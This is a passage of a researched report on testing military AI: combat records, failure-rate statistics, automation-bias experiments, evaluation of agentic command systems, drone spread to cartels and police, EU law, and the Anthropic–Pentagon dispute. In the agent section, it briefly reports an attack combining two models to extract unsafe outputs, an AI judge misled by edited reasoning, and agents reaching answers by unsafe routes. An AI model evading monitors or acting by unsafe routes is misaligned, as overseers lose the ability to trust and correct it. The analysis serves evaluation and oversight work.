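Armies that field an AI system before finishing its tests usually rely instead on its combat record and on a person who approves each action. Both safeguards can reveal faults that a test range would miss, but neither is good at revealing rare ones.

### The case for combat as a test

Combat exposes a system to an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Drones that did well in Western trials failed in Ukraine partly because testers could not easily reproduce Russian jamming. In combat, the system is also operated by tired crews, who may use it in ways its engineers never planned.

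Common faults show up quickly in combat. If a fault affects one flight in ten, a unit has a 96 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 30 flights. A crew that can message the developer and get a correction within days may have a better drone than one that waits months for a test range. Soldiers also benefit from the system while its faults are being fixed. In the earlier invented example of a system that saves 20 lives a month, delaying deployment for six months of testing would result in 120 more deaths.

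Two former directors of the Pentagon's operational test office accept part of this argument. In *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) propose that frontline units try out small updates and prototypes alongside proven equipment, "always in a controlled and reversible way". But they still want independent testers, who they say have repeatedly found critical flaws that others missed. They also argue that cutting tests can slow the adoption of new weapons, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. This is plausible, but they give no figures and have a natural loyalty to the office they ran.

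### What combat records leave out

A crew can often confirm that its drone hit a tank, but a wrongful hit is harder to recognize. If the drone destroys a farmer's truck behind enemy lines, the crew may record it as a military vehicle and count the strike as a success. If crews recognize only one wrongful hit in ten, a system that hits the wrong object 5 percent of the time will appear to do so 0.5 percent of the time.

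Combat records also lack a comparison group. A unit's hit rate might rise after it receives new software because the software is better, or because the weather cleared and the enemy moved its jammers. An army short of equipment could easily solve this problem. A brigade with 400 drones and only 200 guidance modules could assign the modules at random and record the result of every launch. Random assignment would not make anyone wait longer for a module, since there are not enough for every drone anyway.

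Armies have good reason to hide failure rates from the enemy. But secrecy also lets a ministry or manufacturer publish only the flattering results. An independent office with access to the full records could check them without making them public, provided crews had recorded the failures.

### How many uses are enough?

Even complete records may cover too few uses to rule out a serious fault. As with short trials, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

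*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Uses without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the system fails once, an army would need about 473 uses instead of 299 to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

The formula assumes that the uses are independent, which is often untrue in combat. Ten crews might each attack the same kind of vehicle 30 times in the same stretch of forest. In the extreme case, where all of a crew's attacks succeed or fail together, the army has ten independent trials instead of 300, and a failure rate of 26 percent is still plausible. Unrecognized mistakes also weaken the evidence. If crews notice only one wrongful hit in ten, the true rate could be about 10 percent even after 299 attacks with no reported mistakes.

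Any update that could change how the software chooses or tracks targets restarts the count of attacks without a known failure. If a developer releases a new version every two weeks and units make 100 attacks with each one, they will have made 1,000 attacks after 20 weeks. If there are no known failures, the failure rate seems to be at most 0.3 percent. But units have made only 100 of those attacks with the current version, so its failure rate could be as high as 3 percent. With weekly updates, they would make only 50 attacks with each version, and the limit would rise to almost 6 percent.

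Combining the versions' records is reasonable only if the updates did not affect the fault in question. If nine versions never failed and the tenth failed 2 percent of the time, the combined record of 1,000 attacks would still have a 13 percent chance of showing no failures. Fast correction is one of the main advantages of testing in combat, but it also prevents evidence about any one version from building up.

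Developers can recover some of that evidence by keeping a fixed set of recorded scenes and running every new version on it before release. This check, called regression testing, can take minutes and would catch the return of a known fault. It would not show how the new version handles a scene nobody has recorded.

### Do people notice when the software is wrong?

Human approval works only if people reject bad suggestions, and automation bias could make them accept too many of them. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

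Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

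Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The drop to 16 percent is less certain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

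*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the first study who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

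Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates the groups' distrust. The researchers analysed 516 cadet trials, which is roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so the "rejections" seem to include cases where cadets kept an answer that the AI agreed with.

Human reviewers can make deadly mistakes by rejecting correct information from a system. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

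The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment cannot prove it, because they took part in 2025, after chatbots had become common, while the civilians took part in 2022. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). In the experiment, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. An officer who sees the software's suggestion first may find it harder to form an independent view.

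Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still undergoing testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Trusting tested systems makes officers safer only if the tests were real, so good human review depends on testing and cannot replace it.

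### Why did Israeli personnel distrust the software?

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting program and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, according to the abstract of their study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were at risk. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information removed the difference, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

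These results seem to conflict with reports that an Israeli officer approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each, but both could be accurate. Study participants have time to think and no commander demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures can also require staff to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who distrusts the program may still follow them. The Israeli experiments also compared willingness to approve strikes, and a generally reluctant reviewer could still approve the wrong ones.

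A second reviewer may help less than expected. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes research on flight crews who received incorrect automated cues. These crews followed the cues more often and talked less before deciding than crews who used only a paper checklist. Two officers reviewing the same confident recommendation might likewise fail to question each other.

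Reviewing strikes one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Shereshevsky argues that armies have often held back from attacking every lawful target, partly because they could not find them all. Software that finds 50 targets a day removes that limit, so total destruction could rise sharply even if every approval were legally correct. His argument is based on theory, not on the experiments. As one remedy, he considers presuming that a software-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

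### Can existing tests cover AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and decides for itself which information to look up and which tools to use. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system does not select or strike targets autonomously and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

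Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, use Agent Network to ask what such a promise can mean. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents and identified eight assumptions behind them. Agents weaken all eight:

| What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It combines actions in new ways |
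| They know what information the system will receive | It chooses its own sources |
| The system connects to a fixed set of tools | It may gain new tools or helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent | An early difference changes every later step, and memory can link one trial to the next |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory changes as it works |
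| Its objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts help predict how the whole will behave | Agents pass each other messages that nobody wrote in advance |
| A human can understand it and step in | It may act too fast, or on too many things at once |

The first assumption matters because no one can test every action. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and also moving a unit that protects the main force, which is about to attack. Testers might put both moves in the same class and test only the harmless one.

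Memory makes the problem of updates worse. In another of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of nearby ships and passes it from one watch officer to the next, along with its own past conclusions, which it does not distinguish from observations. Its behaviour may therefore change without a software update, so the count of failure-free uses in the earlier calculation might have to restart.

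Testing agents separately does not show how they behave together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two AI models, but less than 3 percent of the time when attacking either model alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it shows why testers need to examine the whole network.

Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is reliable, but they think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. For example, the Pentagon could approve an agent only to summarize ship reports in one region, with separate software blocking any message to a weapons unit. Testers would run each case many times to measure how much the results vary. They would also examine every step the agent takes, because it can reach an acceptable answer by an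 unsafe route. Monitoring would continue after deployment, and the test results would expire on a set date.

Another AI model could help check these long records, but it would need testing too. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised an AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They recommend using such judges to explore results and decide what humans should examine first, not to certify a system.

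Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from about a dozen interviews and from public documents, most of them American, British or NATO. They did not test Agent Network or any other agent. Many of the newer methods they discuss are untested in military command, and secret programs may have better ones. The table is therefore better evidence of what testers need to prove than of how often agents fail.

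They also left it to later research to work out how to prove that human supervision is effective. Approval rates alone are weak evidence, because they rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when officers stop checking. An army could learn more by planting known mistakes among the system's suggestions during an exercise. Even if reviewers caught 60 out of 60 planted mistakes, they might still miss up to about 5 percent of similar ones.

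### Is there a duty to test before war?

Just war theory traditionally covers when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, apply the theory to what states do before a war. They accept that a state may develop AI weapons to protect its people, but argue that doing so gives it two duties.

One approach is to test a weapon rigorously and review its legality before deploying it. AI systems can fail outside the conditions their designers planned for, and operators may not understand why a system recommends an attack. Deploying a weapon too early therefore increases the risk of killing innocent people or starting a war by mistake. Regan and Davidovic want testers to compare each weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same task, and to keep testing it throughout its life.

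The second duty is to avoid frightening other states into deploying untested weapons. Rivals cannot see how capable a weapon's software is, so they may assume the worst. Regan and Davidovic recommend that states explain their testing procedures publicly and avoid talk of an "AI arms race". The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy does describe military AI as a race.

A state under attack could reply that it cannot wait. Its duty to protect its people justifies developing the weapon, and a long trial might leave those people undefended. Before the war, Ukraine also could not have tested its drones against jamming that Russia had not yet developed.

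This reply justifies skipping tests that would lead to more deaths than they prevent, but it does not excuse a state for failing to run tests it could have run in peacetime. It also does not cover tests that take almost no extra time, such as measuring the M16's rate of fire while soldiers were already shooting it. Civilians near a target also bear much of the risk, and a state's duty to protect its own people does not cancel its duties to those civilians.

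Regan and Davidovic's recommendation of gradual deployment offers a partial answer. In the earlier invented example, fielding the system at once led to 60 expected deaths, while six months of testing led to 130. Suppose the army instead used the system only in open country during those six months, and that this kept 70 percent of the benefit with a tenth of the danger. There would be 52 expected deaths: 36 from the lost benefit, 6 from the fault during the restricted period, and 10 from the fault afterwards. A one-month trial before full use would lead to fewer still, 40, if the army could hold out for the month.

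## Do wartime systems spread to police, borders and armed groups?

Weapons and tactics from recent wars have spread to other armies, governments fighting gangs, and drug cartels. There is far less evidence that untested AI has spread with them. In most documented cases, the new users acquired an aircraft design or piloting skills and supplied any AI themselves.

A manufacturer can sell a wartime system to another army, a police force or a border agency. Fighters can take their skills home, and an enemy can capture a weapon and copy it. In each case it matters whether AI functions were transferred, whether the new user tested the system for its own purposes, and whether the wartime record was accepted in place of a test.

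### "Combat-proven" as a selling point

A combat record shows that a weapon has worked at least sometimes against a particular enemy. The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone, became famous after Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2020. When Poland ordered 24 in 2021, its defence minister pointed to their record in war. Ukraine's TB2s did well in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but became much less useful once Russia organized its air defences. A buyer who expected to face such defences would have learned little from the 2020 war.

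Human operators control the TB2's weapons, so its exports are not evidence that AI targeting has spread. The minister's remark also doesn't show that Poland skipped its own tests. But foreign companies now testing in Ukraine will produce more records of this kind, and a Ukrainian combat report can leave out how the product performed.

A weapon's combat record also applies only to the version that was used. The Pentagon has chosen the company Shield AI to add its Hivemind autonomy software to LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone. TWZ's *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* calls the drone "recently combat-proven", but LUCAS saw combat before it had this software, so its record is not evidence of how well Hivemind works.

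### LUCAS, a copy of an Iranian drone

LUCAS is a copy of Iran's Shahed-136, a cheap propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead hundreds of miles. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Russia agreed to pay $1.75 billion to build the Shahed under licence, and China unveiled its own copy in 2024. Iran had itself copied the drone's engine from a German one.

Military Times (2025) reports that American engineers worked from a damaged Shahed captured several years earlier. TWZ's *American-Made Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clones Being Tested By Marines* says the Arizona company SpektreWorks developed LUCAS, its Shahed clone, mainly as a practice target for air defences but also as a weapon. The early Shaheds that Russia used followed preprogrammed routes by satellite navigation, so copying the design would not have supplied AI that recognizes targets. Engineers can learn a drone's shape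 and parts from a captured one, but not how often it fails, so they have to start testing again.

Two official statements from 3 December 2025 raise doubts about how far that testing had gone. In *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025), CENTCOM announced that a squadron of LUCAS drones "designed to operate autonomously" was already in the region. Schauer (2025) reported the same day, in *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*, that evaluators in Arizona were still flying LUCAS with inert payloads because its intended warhead did not exist yet. "We're getting our baby steps in before we conduct safety certification testing," said Colonel Nicholas Law, a Pentagon official in charge of experimentation. Automated target recognition was also still to come.

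American forces first used LUCAS in combat 87 days later, on 28 February 2026, according to Defense News (2026). The Pentagon may have finished the certification in that time, and the deployed drones may have differed from those in the Marine Corps-sponsored tests in Arizona. CENTCOM would not tell TWZ whether its drones carried explosives. The dates therefore show that deployment overlapped with early testing, but not that the drones went into combat untested.

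The LUCAS drone squadron was deployed before the Iran war, so the war cannot explain its early deployment. CENTCOM described the squadron as a deterrent and linked it to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order, four months earlier, to field affordable drones faster. The war probably did help LUCAS win further orders. By mid-March, the Pentagon was planning mass production and its leaders were calling the drone indispensable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). In November, the Pentagon was funding a $9 million trial to prove that robots can build the drone at remote sites, according to Altman (2026) in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*. Each site would need its own quality checks, since earlier strikes don't show whether a later batch has defects.

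It is unclear how autonomous LUCAS is. An American official told TWZ that it has "autonomous coordination" features suited to swarm attacks (*U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*). Lorin Selby, a former naval officer quoted by Aerospace America, said these features keep "humans in the loop". The Washington Times (2026) called AI's role in the final decision to strike an open question. That role would help determine whether LUCAS needs senior review under Directive 3000.09.

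Russia has gone furthest in using combat to develop a copied drone. Ukrainian forces shot down one Geran, Russia's name for the Shahed, a week after workers installed its satellite receiver. CSIS writes that Russian factories can change the drone without lengthy requalification, and that some versions carry a camera with built-in computer vision. But operators can also steer these drones by radio, so the camera is weak evidence that software picks the targets.

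This method has drawbacks. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Geran drones rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May. An apparent Russian technical report blamed a design flaw in a new anti-jamming antenna, though CSIS is not sure that Gerans carried it. Russia accepts that many of the drones it launches will be experiments, but a police force flying drones over its own city could not reasonably accept the same failure rate.

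### Cartel drones in Mexico

The best-known example of wartime skills spreading to armed groups involves Mexican drug cartels. Defense News (2025) reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating Latin Americans who had joined Ukraine's International Legion, its force of foreign volunteers, possibly to learn to fly FPV drones for criminal groups. One suspect, a Mexican known as Águila-7, signed up in March 2024 with false Salvadoran papers and trained in Lviv. The story first appeared in the French outlet Intelligence Online and relies partly on unnamed officials.

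In a 25-second video from October 2026, one of a group of fighters allegedly on Ukraine's side said he belonged to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. *Fiber-optic drones and cartel members at the front* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports that Mexico's president promised an investigation. The video's authenticity is disputed, and the man's claim about himself is not strong evidence.

Cartel drone attacks were in any case increasing before the reported training. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* gives the Mexican army's figures:

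| Period | Drone attacks in Mexico |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

The number rose twentyfold in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the series ends about eight months before Águila-7 enlisted. Mexico's defence secretary had already acknowledged such attacks in April 2021, according to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2026). Training in Ukraine therefore cannot have started the growth, as Kempkey and colleagues also caution.

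The war may have influenced the cartels' methods more than the number of attacks. Their usual weapon is a small commercial drone that drops a grenade or homemade bomb. A video from April 2025 appeared to show the first confirmed use of an FPV drone by a cartel, though the drone did not complete its attack. Mexican authorities have since seized fibre-optic drone technology like that used in Ukraine. Cartels can also copy tactics from combat footage online, according to GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026). Latin American criminal groups also develop their own tactics, according to War on the Rocks.

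*Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Nebraska at Omaha found 221 armed drone incidents attributed to Mexican criminal groups from 2021 to 2025, with 77 people killed. But the army counted 600 in the first half of that period alone. The researchers used public information, which probably misses many attacks in remote villages.

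Other counts suggest that armed-drone use has kept growing across Latin America. ACLED, which tracks political violence, recorded about 670 armed-drone events there between 2018 and August 2026, more than 72 percent of them since January 2025 (Amaya, *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*, 2026). In Colombia, ACLED counted one drone attack by armed groups in 2023 and 149 in 2025 (The Guardian, *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount*, 2026). The country's defence ministry counted none in 2023 and 333 in 2025.

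None of these figures measures the use of AI. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that, so far, human skill has spread but knowledge of AI has not. Fibre-optic control also reduces the need for AI. A cartel has no testing procedure to skip, so any terminal-guidance module it bought would have whatever faults the manufacturer had left. Investigators would have to examine the software on seized drones to find out whether cartels have begun using such modules.

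### Police and border agencies

Haiti's transitional government has used drones against gangs in the capital, Port-au-Prince, according to CSIS. The drones allegedly caused 80 casualties in one day, and nobody could independently verify how many of the victims belonged to gangs. The tactic resembles drone warfare in Ukraine, but there is no public evidence that software selected the targets. It is also unclear whether anyone evaluated the drones for use in a crowded city. The main safety question there is how often an attack harms a bystander, which could not be determined from a record of hitting soldiers in trenches.

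An older US case shows that an agency may plan less testing when it buys an existing product. In 2014, the US border agency hired the Israeli company Elbit to build surveillance towers in Arizona. It wanted an existing system and planned only a limited trial by users. The Government Accountability Office urged it to test the towers more fully, in the border's varied conditions, before full production. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed, arguing that its shorter programme would provide most of the same information. The towers' radars and cameras mainly gave agents images to interpret, so the case is evidence of a shortcut in testing, not of the spread of AI.

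Skydio's drones use AI to navigate and avoid obstacles, and the company sells them to American police departments as well as armies. But Skydio first developed this technology for civilian customers. The jamming that defeated its drones in Ukraine is a much smaller problem for most police, who need to know other things, such as how the drones behave near power lines and crowds. A poor war record could therefore mislead police as much as a good one.

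### When a military system comes under EU law

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems only if they are used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, regardless of who built them. According to the act's preamble, a military system comes under the act if someone uses it for another purpose, such as policing, even temporarily. The new user must then make sure that it complies. A product marketed to both armies and police must comply from the start.

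The preamble helps courts interpret the act but is not binding by itself, and governments and critics could dispute what counts as national security. A government might argue that software used to monitor a border qualifies, while critics might call it ordinary migration control.

The act does not require every system it covers to pass a test. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include most facial recognition that identifies people at a distance and some software for assessing migrants or criminal evidence. The provider of such a system must test it for its intended purpose against measures chosen in advance, so a battlefield record would not be enough for a police system. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the act's requirements, though it can do this itself for most police and border uses. Software that only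 steers a drone falls mostly under aviation law.

The act lets a national authority allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the underlying requirements. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue. In urgent cases, police can start using the system without permission if they request it during the use or promptly afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results, but by then they may already have arrested someone because of a false match.

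Most of these safeguards do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for police, border and similar uses. The act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including to former military systems that police use. They ban building facial-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, and using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

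Public authorities also have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. A police force that today bought a facial-recognition program used in a war zone would have to follow the prohibitions and data-protection law, but it might not need a conformity assessment for more than three years.

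## Has military demand changed how AI companies test and restrict their models?

Three large AI companies loosened their limits on military use in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the Pentagon cut off a fourth, Anthropic, which refused to drop its last two limits. There is much less evidence that military demand has changed safety testing, and there appears to be no public case of a developer shortening a frontier model's pre-release evaluation because an armed force wanted the model sooner.

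AI companies can change their tests and their use restrictions independently. Tests measure how a model behaves, while use restrictions, usually clauses in a contract, limit what customers may do with it. For example, a company could start letting an army use its model for targeting and still run all the same tests.

### Which limits did companies change?

| Date | Company | Change | Company's explanation |
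|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on developing weapons | The old wording left it unclear whether work such as cybersecurity with a Pentagon research agency was allowed |
| November 2024 | Meta | Let US national-security agencies and their contractors use its Llama models, despite a general ban on military use | American models should stay ahead of China's |
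| February 2025 | Google | Removed a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Withdrew some cloud storage and AI services from an Israeli military unit | It does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians |

OpenAI, Meta and Google did not say a particular war prompted their changes. Rivalry with China and the prospect of government contracts explain them at least as well as the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza.

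Microsoft tightened its limits because of a war. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that developed Lavender, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, found support for parts of the report and disabled some of the services the unit used. It acted only after journalists discovered the problem, and it could act because the unit was renting its servers. Meta could not do the same with Llama, which customers can download and run on their own computers.

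### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

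The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into all its contracts for AI services.

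Under that term, the law is the only limit on what the military may do with a model, and the law permits a lot. American policy allows autonomous weapons that have passed the required tests and reviews. The government can also buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, as Anthropic's chief executive pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). AI could combine such records into a picture of almost anyone's life.

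Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. It objected to mass surveillance on principle, because it thought the law had not caught up with what AI can do. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to run them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on improving them.

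Amodei linked the weapons limit to Claude's training and testing, telling the Pentagon that, judging by these, the model was not safe for the prohibited use. Removing the clause would have let the military use Claude for a task that its developer believed it could not do reliably. The military would then have needed to run its own tests to find out whether Anthropic was right.

### The Pentagon's case

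Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official argued that both limits had a large gray area, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception, but an officer under attack cannot wait for a company to respond.

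Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Michael took the executive's questioning as a sign that Anthropic might stop its software from working. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in that operation.

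There is also a democratic argument, which is that voters choose the government that directs the armed forces but not Anthropic's managers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argued that a company is free to decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

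The practical argument is weaker than it appears. Anthropic could not enforce the clause by technical means or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. If Claude unexpectedly refused a request, the cause would be its training, which a new contract would not change. Models from companies that accept "any lawful use" can also refuse requests, so the Pentagon needs to test any supplier's model for refusals.

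### The measures of February and March 2026

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he might designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who could sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

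Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day, when Claude was still part of Maven.

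The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement, covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and not everything that contractors did with Anthropic. Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition so that troops would not lose it in the middle of major combat operations.

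OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and describes red lines similar to Anthropic's, but relies on contractual and technical safeguards to maintain them, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologized for the memo's tone. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards work without testing them on the classified networks where they operate.

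On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon did not add evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity to match. But using several suppliers has advantages for safety as well as speed. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any one model can fall behind. A military with several models can also replace one that turns out to be faulty.

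### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court | Refused to suspend the designation while the case continued |
| 27 August | District court in California | Set aside the designation under a 2010 law |
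| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law, by two votes to one |

The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticizing official policy. She noted that officials were still discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, which made little sense if they thought the company was a saboteur.

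The 2018 law is broader. As Bot Mutiny explains, the D.C. Circuit majority read it to cover the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its use, even with good intentions. The majority held that the law applied to Anthropic because the company shapes what each new version of Claude will do. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deception or subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

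The majority's reading could affect model training as well as contracts. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain lawful tasks because the model does them badly in tests might now worry that the Pentagon will treat the refusals as manipulation. No company is known to have removed a safeguard for this reason.

The dispute was already months old when the Iran war began, but the war influenced the courts. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

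The August ruling was still in effect after the D.C. Circuit's decision (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), but the 2018 law is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, writes that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 and that a rehearing is likely. The case was still open in November.

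### Could tests have replaced trust?

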